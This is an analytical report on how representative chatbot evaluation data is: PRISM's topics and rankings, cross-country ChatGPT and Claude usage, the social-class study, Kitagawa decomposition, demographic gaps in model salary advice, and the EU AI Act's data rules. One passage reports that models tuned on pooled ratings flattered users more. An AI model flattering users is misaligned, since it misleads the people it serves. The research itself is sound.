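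On average, the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in whether a message was on a given topic. This measure is bound to be low for rare topics, even when groups differ noticeably. For example, the share of messages about gender and LGBTQ+ identity was about 1.7 times as large for women as for men, but that difference alone explains only about 0.2% of the variation. Knowing someone's gender is therefore almost useless for predicting their next question, but a developer deciding how many test questions to include on each topic should still account for the difference.

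The 22 topics are also broad. The cluster on elections and political parties includes questions about Donald Trump, French parties and Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice. An American and an Australian who each ask about their own country's politics count as asking about the same topic, though a chatbot may have much more information about one country than the other.

### People who ask the same thing

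The team also looked for much smaller clusters of nearly identical messages and found 273 with more than one author. They averaged 3.8 messages, so together they contain about 13% of all the opening messages. To measure how mixed the authors were, the team used entropy, which is zero when everyone belongs to one category and highest when people are spread evenly. For each characteristic,

score = (entropy of the cluster) / (average entropy of random groups of the same size) − 1

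If a cluster has four authors, two men and two women, its entropy for gender is 1. Random groups of four average about 0.78, so the score is 0.28. If all four are women, the score is −1. The team added up the scores for gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region, and found that 84% of the clusters were at least as mixed as chance predicts. But the test is lenient because it allows for random variation, and a cluster of two or three people has to be very uniform to fail.

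The less mixed clusters mostly concerned national politics. Mostly white Americans asked about gun laws, and white people in the UK asked about Brexit and Scottish independence. Smaller clusters dealt with Indigenous treaty rights in Australia and New Zealand, or with politics in Mexico, Argentina and Chile. By contrast, questions about abortion came from many countries, and half of the 14 people who asked whether God exists were religious. People from different backgrounds evidently ask many of the same big moral questions but different questions about public affairs at home.

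In 40 cases, two or more people sent the same message and received exactly the same reply, but their scores differed by an average of 35 points. When three people asked whether God exists and a chatbot answered only "yes", one scored the reply 71 and the other two scored it 17. In 44 other cases, one person received identical replies from different chatbots, and their scores differed by an average of only 6 points.

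The slider therefore adds little noise, but part of the 35 points may still not reflect preferences, because some people score everything higher than others do. Many of the shared messages were also just greetings. Three people who received the same reply to "Hello" scored it 1, 24 and 100, and differences in their values probably don't explain so wide a gap.

### Rankings by topic and by region

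The team ranked the chatbots using 6,669 conversations from people who had equal numbers of each conversation type. The method works like an endless tournament that starts with one chatbot as champion. In each round, a randomly picked challenger replaces the champion with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins in past contests between the two. A chatbot's score is the share of time it spends as champion.

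Cohere's Command ranked first overall. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked fourth, but its rank ranged from second to ninth depending on the type of conversation. It did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly when participants could talk about anything. Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who wanted a ranking for everyday use would therefore have to give the unguided conversations more than the one-third weight they have here.

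Rankings also changed with region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These shifts are less certain than those between types of conversation. Each type contributed more than 2,200 conversations, but only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa. When the team ranked the chatbots using random samples of 100 people, the results varied so much by chance that the top ten were almost level.

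As with HUMAINE's rankings by age, even a real regional difference could come from the questions people ask. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens than women do, when GPT-4 is bad at the subject. Using equal numbers of each conversation type only partly solves this problem, because people in different countries choose different controversies to discuss. Comparing groups within a single topic would again leave small samples, since PRISM has only about 168 contests for each pair of chatbots, or roughly five per topic before dividing them by group.

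The questions may also help explain why OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, whose users ask more about programming. PRISM's participants scored refusals about 9 points lower than other replies of similar length and format. A chatbot that avoids controversial subjects will lose more points on PRISM's questions than on requests for code.

### Who chooses the model

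In the third experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They drew panels of participants and, for each panel, selected whichever of the 21 existing chatbots its members had rated highest on average. They then measured how satisfied the whole national sample, and particular groups within it, were with that chatbot. They repeated the draw many times for each kind of panel. Ideally, they write, they would have trained separate models on feedback from different groups.

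Some panels were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The smaller the random panel, the more often it chose a chatbot that the sample as a whole liked less. Panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the whole sample than random panels of 100 people did. Results for the UK were similar.

Panels of 100 white Americans were an exception. They appeared to produce higher average satisfaction than random panels of the same size, but lower satisfaction among non-white people. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 75% of the population is white and there are two chatbots with these average ratings:

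| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 72 | 69 |
| Non-white people | 62 | 68 |
| Everyone | 69.5 | 68.75 |

White people prefer A by 3 points, but in the population as a whole it leads by less than 1. A panel's ratings are noisy, so a white panel might choose A 80% of the time and a mixed panel only 60%. The white panel's choices would then give the population an average of 69.35, slightly more than the mixed panel's 69.2, but non-white people would get 63.2 instead of 64.4. The overall average is higher because the white panel chooses the majority's favourite more often. Non-white people lose more than white people gain, but they count for only a quarter of the average. A developer who checks only average satisfaction would therefore prefer the white panel.

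The real differences were small, and the samples may have been unrepresentative in ways nobody measured. The team also drew the panels from the same people whose satisfaction it then calculated. The experiment cannot show whether panels chose differently because of their tastes or their questions.

No panel could have chosen a chatbot that pleased everyone. In the US sample, participants preferred even the most popular chatbot only 45% of the time when it was among those shown, usually four. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four, but the share could only be lower if participants compared it with all 20 rivals at once. Some of the other 55% of choices reflect a weak answer in a particular conversation rather than a settled preference for another chatbot.

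### Training on PRISM's raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) later came closer to the ideal experiment in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowing the method used to select members of citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's raters in any country, matching it to US adults on seven characteristics, including religion and education. They then trained small Llama models on the panel's preferences, on all raters' preferences, and on all raters' preferences weighted by each rater's chance of being selected for such a panel.

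Researchers compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had drawn up in an earlier project. The models trained on the panel's data did best, although there was much less of it, and the unweighted models did worst. Since most of PRISM's participants live outside the US, this mainly shows that matching raters to a population brings a model closer to that population's stated principles. It does not show whether minorities within the population were more satisfied.

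In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 to compare four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the version trained on their own past ratings in 31.8% of first comparisons, the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%, and the unmodified model in 22.0%. They preferred a version that received a description of the user in its instructions in 17.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the pooled ratings, and tailoring the model to the individual added little.

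One explanation is that people with different tastes often ask different questions, so a model trained on pooled ratings can learn to answer each kind of question the way the people who ask it prefer. But part of the benefit came from longer answers, and the trained models also flattered users more.

### How far PRISM reflects everyday questions

PRISM's topics are a poor guide to what the participants normally ask. In the survey, 27% of those who had used language models said they had done so for programming help, but none of the 22 topics is about programming. The largest topic was managing relationships, though only 8% had used the models for relationship advice. The instructions to discuss values and controversies explain much of this, and some participants asked about Christmas because of the time of year. The analysis also covers only opening messages, so it misses questions that people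 asked after a greeting.

About 99% of the text is in English because the team recruited only fluent speakers. The participants were also younger and better educated than most populations, and were used to online work. Agarwal and colleagues, who built PLURAL, object that PRISM is heavily Western and has too few people in each country to train national versions of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's candidate answers are so alike that standard training methods struggle to learn some differences in values from them.

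The 21 chatbots date from 2023 or earlier and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, so their rankings are now only of historical interest. Among participants who returned for *PRISM-X*, daily use of language models rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and people who use a chatbot every day probably ask it different questions from people who are trying it out. However, 92% of these returning participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their views.

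Simulated users cannot replace newer records. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the four versions in the same order as the humans did, but they raised different topics, and their conversations were much more alike.

### Topic choice in a Korean conversation corpus

A Korean project shows a similar problem in conversations between people. In 2020, the National Institute of Korean Language, a government body, assembled a corpus of 2,232 recorded conversations for training dialogue systems. It sampled regions in proportion to their population and sought equal numbers from 12 groups defined by age and sex. In *Who Is Missing?*, Kwak, An and Park (2022) found that the quotas had not even balanced the sexes, since 2,064 of the 2,739 participants were women.

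Participants chose from 15 general topics, such as family and sports, or 13 news articles. Men favoured sports, and interest in family and health grew with age. Teenage boys often chose to talk about their life goals and teenage girls about school. Friends and relatives who applied together tended to be the same age and sex. Kwak and colleagues warn that these patterns can bias the topics in a corpus, and equal quotas would not prevent this. If mostly older people talk about health, a system trained on the corpus will learn little about how teenagers discuss it.

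The list of articles also affected the results. An earlier study of online news reading had found that Korean women strongly preferred cultural news, but this preference did not appear in the corpus. The institute's article from the culture section was about immigration, so anyone who wanted to talk about books, music or films had no suitable article.

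## What people in different countries ask, and how topic changes the answers

PRISM's participants chose their own questions, but its instructions steered most conversations towards values and controversies. People's ordinary chat histories avoid this problem. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a platform for small paid online jobs. Each participant downloaded their full ChatGPT history, and a script on their own computer removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. The conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026.

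### Fixed categories and local topics

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first sorted the conversations into the 24 topic categories that OpenAI uses in its own research, which fall into a few broad groups. The shares of these groups resembled OpenAI's global figures. Practical guidance was the largest at 28.8%, followed by seeking information (22.0%), writing (21.5%) and technical help (8.5%). But questions about symptoms and religious practice both count as practical guidance, so two countries can have the same share of it even if their users ask about quite different things.

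The researchers then looked for topics in each country separately, without fixed categories. As in PRISM, software grouped conversations with similar meanings. It began with 500 small clusters per country and merged similar ones until 36 to 53 topics remained. AI models drafted and checked the topic names, and the researchers reviewed them.

| | India | Nigeria | Brazil | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
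| Participants | 557 | 243 | 246 | 206 |
| Men | 77% | 53% | 45% | 76% |
| Median age | 25 | 30 | 32 | 24 |
| Personal use, as opposed to work or coursework | 61.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| Some leading topics | Health 8.0%, online earning 5.7% | Current affairs 7.0% | Health 9.2%, self-reflection 5.5% | Urdu–English translation 7.2%, online earning 5.9% |

Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and health was the largest in India and Brazil. Self-reflection was among the top five topics in Brazil but was not in the top 15 anywhere else. The researchers grouped the topics into ten themes to compare countries. Health made up 17.3% of conversations in Brazil and 10.1% in India, while finance and earning made up 17.7% in India and 3.3% in Nigeria.

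The contrast between the two methods is weaker than the paper suggests. OpenAI's 24 categories include health and self-care, and translation, and Pakistan also ranks first for translation and Brazil first for health when these categories are used. Much of the similarity between countries therefore came from using broad groups. Clustering added detail, such as which pair of languages was being translated, and found topics that OpenAI's categories lack, such as religion and earning money online.

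Clustering also has problems. The researchers decided by eye when to stop merging topics, and ended up with 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. Brazil's topics are therefore broader on average, which inflates their shares. The paper reports that the religion theme appeared only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but the researchers assigned topics to themes by looking for keywords in the topics' names, so the result means only that no Indian or Brazilian topic had a religious keyword in its name. The paper itself gives an example of a Brazilian who pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation.

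The shares count conversations rather than people, so heavy users affect them most. A quarter of the participants had more than about 190 conversations each, while another quarter had 15 or fewer. Pakistan had only 206 participants, so a few people who translate something every day could noticeably raise its translation share.

### Differences within countries

Within each country, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared men with women and three age groups with one another. To account for heavy users, they repeatedly resampled people rather than individual conversations. Twenty-one differences looked real when tested one at a time.

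But running many tests produces false alarms. Comparing ten themes once by gender and three times by age in each of four countries takes up to 160 tests on the themes alone. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about eight apparent differences, and the researchers found 13. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the differences that pass.

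Only four of the 21 passed. Indian women used ChatGPT for coursework more than Indian men did (26% of conversations against 18%). In Brazil, men talked more about programming than women did, and people aged 18 to 25 talked more about education than those over 35. In Pakistan, the youngest group talked more about programming than the oldest.

The other 17 differences may still be real. In the Pakistani sample, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's, a larger gap than the one in India. But that sample included only 50 women, so the data are compatible with anything from a share 26 percentage points higher for women to one 3 points higher for men.

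The differences between countries look more convincing, but the researchers did not run the same tests on them. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from convenience samples whether a difference reflects national circumstances or who happened to sign up. Brazil's participants were older and mostly women, while Pakistan's were mostly men, and more than half were 25 or younger. People who do small paid jobs online also have an obvious reason to ask ChatGPT how to earn money online, so that topic may be prominent more because of Clickworker than because of India or Pakistan.

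### Company records of use by country

AI companies can study far more conversations. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gave the company's first country-by-country figures on what people use ChatGPT for. Making, finding or analysing media such as images accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Indians asked coding questions at nearly three times the global median rate and education questions at nearly twice that rate.

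Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Work was the most common use overall. The share of coursework was highest in the poorest countries, while the share of personal use was highest in rich ones. Anthropic suggests that early users in poorer countries concentrate on a few valuable applications, and that the free version of Claude is better suited to coursework than to complex tasks such as software engineering. If so, the questions people ask in a country depend partly on what they can afford, not only on what they want to know.

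The company figures sometimes differ sharply from those for the donated conversations. OpenAI classed about 35% of Indian messages as work, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed 18.5% of Indian conversations as work. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, according to the 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, but programming made up 7.6% of the donated Indian conversations. A test for Indian users based on Claude's records would therefore be mostly about code, while one based on the donated conversations would have about one programming question in 13.

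Brazil gives the clearest comparison, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Anthropic's instructions to separate work, coursework and personal use. Brazil had one of the highest shares of work use on Claude, but the highest share of personal use of the four countries in the donated ChatGPT conversations. The classification method is unlikely to explain this difference. More likely, Brazilians who choose Claude have different jobs and interests from those who use ChatGPT and do small jobs on Clickworker.

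Each company also leaves out some of its own users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, last updated in October 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. OpenAI doesn't collect gender, so it infers likely gender from first names. One advantage of the smaller study is that participants supplied their own ages and genders with the conversations they donated.

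### Social class in the UK and the US

Differences in wealth can also lead people in the same country to ask different questions. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and the US through Prolific and collected 6,482 of their past chatbot requests. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. The researchers called the bottom three rungs lower class, the top three upper class and the rest middle class.

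Middle- and upper-class participants more often used chatbots for writing, coding, mathematics and data analysis. Lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. All three classes asked about money, but lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt or find a cheap place to live, while upper-class participants asked about cryptocurrency and how long to invest. A "finance" category would group these questions together, just as OpenAI's broad groups combine different needs in different countries.

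The differences in tasks between classes are statistically significant but small. The reported figures give a Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, of about 0.10 for class and tasks. This value is approximate because participants could name several tasks, and the standard test assumes one answer each. Class is more strongly associated with how often people use chatbots, at about 0.18, and the upper class used them most.

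Upper-class participants also wrote shorter requests, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for lower-class participants, and used slightly more abstract words. Bassignana and colleagues worry that chatbots may give worse service to people who write in simple, concrete language, but they did not measure the quality of the answers. They also warn that some participants may have had a chatbot invent their "past" requests.

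Their findings matter for benchmarks because the tasks more common among better-off people are easier to test. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and researchers have standard ways to score a summary, but judging a brainstorming session usually requires asking people what they prefer. A benchmark designer who picks tasks because they are easy to mark will therefore tend, unintentionally, to pick those that better-off people use more.

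### Dividing a gap between questions and answers

Differences in what groups ask affect the quality of the answers they get only if a chatbot answers some kinds of question better than others. Suppose religion replaces farming in the earlier example. Group A, with 80% coding questions, averages 0.84, and group B, with 80% religious ones, averages 0.66, but both groups average 0.75 on a test split evenly between the two topics.

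If B's religious questions score only 0.5 instead of 0.6, because the model learned less about B's religion, the gap grows to 0.26. In 1955, the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a gap into two parts:

Q(A) − Q(B) = Σ [s(A,t) − s(B,t)] × [q(A,t) + q(B,t)]/2 + Σ [q(A,t) − q(B,t)] × [s(A,t) + s(B,t)]/2

As before, s is the share of a group's questions that are about topic t, and q is the quality of the answers the group gets on that topic. The first sum is the part of the gap due to the groups' different mix of questions. For each topic, it multiplies the difference in shares by the average quality of the two groups' answers. The second sum is the part due to differences in answer quality on the same topic, and it multiplies the difference in quality by the average share.

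| | Share of A's questions | Share of B's questions | Quality for A | Quality for B | Due to the mix | Due to unequal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.54 | 0 |
| Religion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| All questions | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 | +0.21 | +0.05 |

Of the 0.26 gap, 0.21 comes from the mix and 0.05 from unequal answers. The half-and-half test would now give A 0.75 and B 0.70. It detects only the 0.05 from unequal answers, because it gives both groups the same mix.

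Kitagawa used averages because the result otherwise depends on which group's shares are used as weights. The unequal answers on religion account for only 0.02 of the gap with A's shares, because A seldom asks about religion, and for 0.08 with B's. The formula takes the midpoint, 0.05.

Better answers about religion in general would help B more than A and shrink the part due to the mix. The other part would shrink only if the developer improved the model's knowledge of B's religion in particular.

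The division also depends on how finely the analyst defines topics. If coding and religion both counted as "seeking help", the two groups would have identical mixes, and the whole gap of 0.26 would appear to come from unequal answers. In real data, one country's requests for practical guidance might be mostly medical and another's mostly religious. An analyst using OpenAI's broad groups would then mistake this difference in topics for worse answers to the same kind of question.

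Real question mixes differ much less than 80 to 20. The largest difference reported for the ten themes is in finance and earning, which has a share of 17.7% in India and 3.3% in Nigeria. If answers on that theme scored 0.3 lower than answers on everything else, this difference would lower India's average score by about 0.04 relative to Nigeria's. The same calculation for health in Brazil and India gives about 0.02. The effects of several such topics could add up or cancel out. Nobody has yet combined measured question mixes with measured answer quality for these countries, so the actual gaps are unknown.

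### How earlier topics change later advice

A person's earlier questions can also change the answer to their next one. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added a new question to the end of each conversation in PRISM, as if the same user had asked it. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The researchers worded each question the same way for every user and designed it so that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

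The two models tested, a Llama and a Qwen model, still answered differently depending on who the user was. In some of the five areas, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men. Both models suggested lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white ones. They were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits.

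The statistically significant differences here can be very small. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the model's probability of answering "yes", and with 8,011 conversations even a tiny shift in that probability can be significant. For the medical and legal topics, they chose the questions on which each model was least certain. The largest average gap in salary between groups was just over $400.

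Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models and a sample of the same questions, using both PRISM and the English conversations in Community Alignment. They recorded the models' answers rather than probabilities. When salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other four areas, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points for legal questions to 2.2 for benefits. They asked 50 questions in each area, so a gap of 2.2 points is about one answer.

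The largest difference in recommended salary between any two of the thousands of conversations was $20,000, far more than the $342 difference between group averages. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a maximum, while averaging over many people removes most of the variation from the second, whatever its cause.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers paired PRISM users and sorted the pairs into four sets by whether the two people belonged to the same group and whether they had discussed the same topic. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma, a Google model, recommended to the two people in a pair.

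| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same topic got salaries $1,483 apart on average. Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to that gap, while changing the group adds $4 to $25. Topic therefore matters much more than group, but most of the variation comes from something else. PRISM's 22 topics are broad, and narrower ones might explain more. In Community Alignment, where the "topic" is the exact opening prompt, a regression on prompt, style and demographics explained 78% of the variation in one model's salary advice, and the prompts were the strongest predictors.

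Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and conversations about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Other effects are harder to explain. For example, people who had been talking about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor about an unrelated symptom.

Groups differ in the topics they raise, so topic can act as a proxy for group. Younger PRISM participants talked more about finding a job, which helps explain why the salaries recommended to them were slightly lower. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the already small influence of demographic characteristics typically fell by only about 15%, so topic is at best a partial proxy.

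These results cast more doubt on Kearney and colleagues' explanation than on their numbers, since both studies found salary gaps of a few hundred dollars. Kearney and colleagues attributed the differences to the way people write, from which a model might guess their identity. But they controlled only for whether a conversation was unguided or about values or controversy, not for its specific topic, and they acknowledge that they did not examine which features of the conversations mattered. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics of PRISM's users. It did better than always naming the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency.

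The direction of such small gaps also seems to depend on the model. Kearney and colleagues found that older users got lower salary recommendations, while the later study found the opposite. In Kearney's experiment, the two models' biases on legal questions also tended to run in opposite directions, so neither study is a sound basis for concluding that chatbots in general favour the young or the old.

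Neplenbroek and colleagues told two models to consider possible biases and treat all groups fairly, which did little to help. The number of significant group differences fell from 16 to 9 on political questions but hardly changed on questions about benefits and salaries.

Both studies test topic as context for the same final question, so the results don't measure how well a chatbot answers the different questions different people ask. They therefore can't supply the quality figures that Kitagawa's formula needs. Neither study scored the answers for correctness. The studies do show a weakness in ordinary benchmarks, which usually put each question in a new conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the differences between groups were much smaller than the difference between having any earlier conversation and having none.

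### Drawing test questions from real use

The most direct way to make a test reflect what people ask is to draw its questions from usage records. A developer could treat countries as strata, sample the same number of conversations from each, and limit how many come from any one person so that heavy users don't dominate. Topics would then appear in roughly the proportions in which people raise them. Locally written tests may not match those proportions, because their writers choose the topics.

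A sample of conversations with an AI product represents the people who use it. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, the index was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so a working-age person in Singapore accounted, on average, for about 23 times as much use as one in Nigeria. Sampling the same number of conversations from each country would correct the imbalance between countries but not within them. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) ranks India second to the United States in total use but describes adoption there as concentrated. Indian users in the sample may have little in common with the majority of Indians, who don't use Claude.

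People who try a chatbot and give up also disappear from later usage records. Suppose 100 people ask about coding and 100 about religion, with the same scores as before, so that 90 coding questions and 60 religious ones get good answers. If everyone who gets a bad answer leaves, the next month's records contain 90 people asking about coding and 60 asking about religion. Religion's share has fallen from 50% to 40%, and average quality has risen from 0.75 to 0.78, although the chatbot has not improved. After another month, religion's share is 31% and average quality is 0.81. If a developer updated the test from each month's records, the scores would keep rising because the users the chatbot served worst were leaving.

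Real users are more patient than this, and some will keep using the chatbot but stop asking about the subjects it handles badly, which has a similar effect on the records. Anthropic makes the same point about its own estimates of how often Claude succeeds. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate overstates what the model can do.

Privacy rules remove more of the rare questions. Anthropic's analysis drops any country, or combination of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. When it groups requests by subject without fixed categories, it requires at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. These protections are sensible, but a subject that matters only to a small group may never reach the threshold. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella publish topic labels but not the conversations, because years of someone's chat history can identify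 them even without a name. They will give academic researchers access to part of the text under an agreement. Most outsiders could therefore use the study to decide how many questions a test needs on each topic, but would have to get the questions elsewhere.

Taking a question out of its conversation can also change its meaning. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 conversations that software had classed as mainly expressive, meaning that people were sharing feelings or reflections. Nearly all of them also contained a request, and the personal details determined what a useful answer would be. One person, for example, listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A test that kept only the final question would be easier to mark but would not measure whether the chatbot took the symptoms into account. In India, 31% of these expressive conversations were in a language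 other than English, compared with 11% of those that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task. An English-only sample would therefore leave out a larger share of the expressive conversations than of the task conversations.

The records also go out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time and that its users are becoming more global. In India, work was the main use of individual accounts until early 2025, when other uses overtook it. A test that used 2024 records to represent today's Indian users would include too many questions about work and almost none about making images.

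A developer can fill some of these gaps by asking people. It could survey households to find out what non-users would want to know, and send a short questionnaire to people who cancel their accounts to find out which answers disappointed them. What people say they would ask is a weaker guide than what they actually ask, since people who have never used a chatbot may not know what to ask it, but the developer has no behaviour to sample for people who have left no records.

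## The European Union's requirement of representative data

In most of the cases so far, developers could decide whom and what their data represented. Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will soon set a legal minimum in the European Union (EU) by requiring representative data for "high-risk" AI systems.

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a medical device. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. Systems with a listed use are exempt if they pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, as a tool that ranks job applicants does.

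### What Article 10 requires

The article covers training, validation and test data. Developers use validation data to tune a model before the final test. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires all three to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people or groups on whom the provider (usually the developer) intends the system to be used. If a high-risk system involves no model training, these rules apply only to its test data.

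Paragraph 4 separately requires datasets to take into account whatever is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used.

Both duties depend on the system's intended purpose, so a provider has to name a target population. More than a third of the papers that Sen and colleagues reviewed did not name one. The article gives no number for "sufficiently" and does not specify whether groups should appear in proportion to their size or in large enough numbers to measure how well the system works for each.

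The article also allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements. A provider could reasonably combine German and Polish records to cover both countries. But if training and test data can also count as one combination, a group could appear only in the training data, and nobody would learn the system's error rate for it. The wording does not clearly exclude this reading, although it would defeat the purpose of testing.

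Providers must also document where the data came from and what they assume it measures, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. Recital 67, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies the same quality standards to labels, which in hiring are often recruiters' past judgements.

### A tool that ranks nurses

Suppose a company sells Austrian hospitals a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Its data has to represent the applicants, who may differ from working nurses and from the nurses hospitals hired. Hospitals keep the best records on the people they hired, so a dataset built from those records would leave out everyone they turned down. Adding the rejected applicants would correct the proportions, but nobody knows how well those people would have done the job.

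Suppose also that 12% of applicants trained abroad. A random test set of 2,000 applications would contain about 240 of them. The most serious error is rejecting a qualified applicant, and a tester can measure its rate only on qualified applicants. If half of the 240 are qualified, the tester has 120 people to measure it on. If the true error rate is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 3.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 400 qualified people, or 800 applicants who trained abroad, which is 40% of the test set. A provider could argue that a test set that overrepresents this group still has the "appropriate statistical properties", since weighting can restore the true proportions.

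The setting can matter even when every group has the right share of the data. Suppose a screening tool passes 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. At a hospital where half the applicants are qualified, 90% of those it passes will be qualified. That figure drops to 50% at a hospital where only one applicant in ten is qualified, even though the tool still passes the same percentages of qualified and unqualified applicants. A provider that wants to sell to both hospitals therefore needs data from both kinds of setting.

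The data must also account for the other parts of the setting. Austrian diplomas have their own names, and many applicants now write their letters with a chatbot, which they did not do in 2021. A hospital may use the tool to pick ten people for interview or only to screen out those without a licence. Under Article 42 of the Act, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting is presumed to meet the paragraph 4 duty, which makes compliance easier to show.

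### Does the setting include people's questions?

A test set can represent the right people without representing the tasks the system will be given. The part of Article 10 about groups concerns the people on whom the system is used, here the applicants, but the recruiters give the tool its tasks. A rural hospital may mostly advertise jobs in elderly care, and a university hospital jobs in surgery. A test set with the right mix of applicants but only surgical vacancies would miss much of the rural hospital's use. The words "contextual" and "functional" in paragraph 4 seem broad enough to cover this, so the paragraph probably requires the provider to vary the vacancies too.

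Suppose the tool also has a chat window where applicants can ask about the job. What they type is part of the "behavioural" setting on any natural reading, and a provider that tested the chat only with questions invented by its own staff would have trouble defending that choice. But paragraph 4 concerns the setting as a whole and does not require a separate question mix for each group. If 30% of the questions from applicants who trained abroad are about recognition of foreign diplomas, and nobody else asks about it, the topic makes up 3.6% of all questions. A representative sample of 500 real questions would include only about 18 on this topic, so the provider could satisfy a reasonable reading of paragraph 4 and still know little about how well the chat answers a question that matters to this group.

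The duty also applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and the provider defines that purpose. A separate chatbot that answered applicants' questions but was not used to select them would probably not be high-risk.

### Ethnicity data and privacy

To check whether the tool treats ethnic minorities worse, the company has to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Its "special categories" include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Sex and age are not among them, so a developer can check those strata under the ordinary data protection rules.

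Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act included an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. A provider may use special-category data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for this purpose. The provider must limit re-use and protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes. It must restrict access to authorised people and document that access. No other party may receive or see the data. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed this data and why no other data would do.

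The first condition prevents a company from routinely collecting everyone's ethnicity. Anonymous statistics may be enough to show whether a dataset contains too few people from a minority. Measuring each group's error rate is harder, because someone has to link each applicant's ethnicity to the tool's decision before the data is anonymised.

Guessing ethnicity from names instead can hide much of the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of qualified applicants, and the tool wrongly rejects 20% of them and 10% of the majority. If the guesses are wrong for one person in ten in each group, half of the people labelled as minority actually belong to the majority. The measured error rates are then 15% for the minority and about 10% for the majority, so the gap appears to be about 5 points instead of 10.

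Some of the safeguards make testing harder. A hospital has direct contact with applicants, but the company that built the tool usually does not. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent the hospital from giving the company ethnicity data that it collected under this exception. Deletion protects applicants if hackers later break into the company's systems, but the company may then have to ask again to test a new version. Applicants can refuse to answer, and those who fear discrimination may refuse most often.

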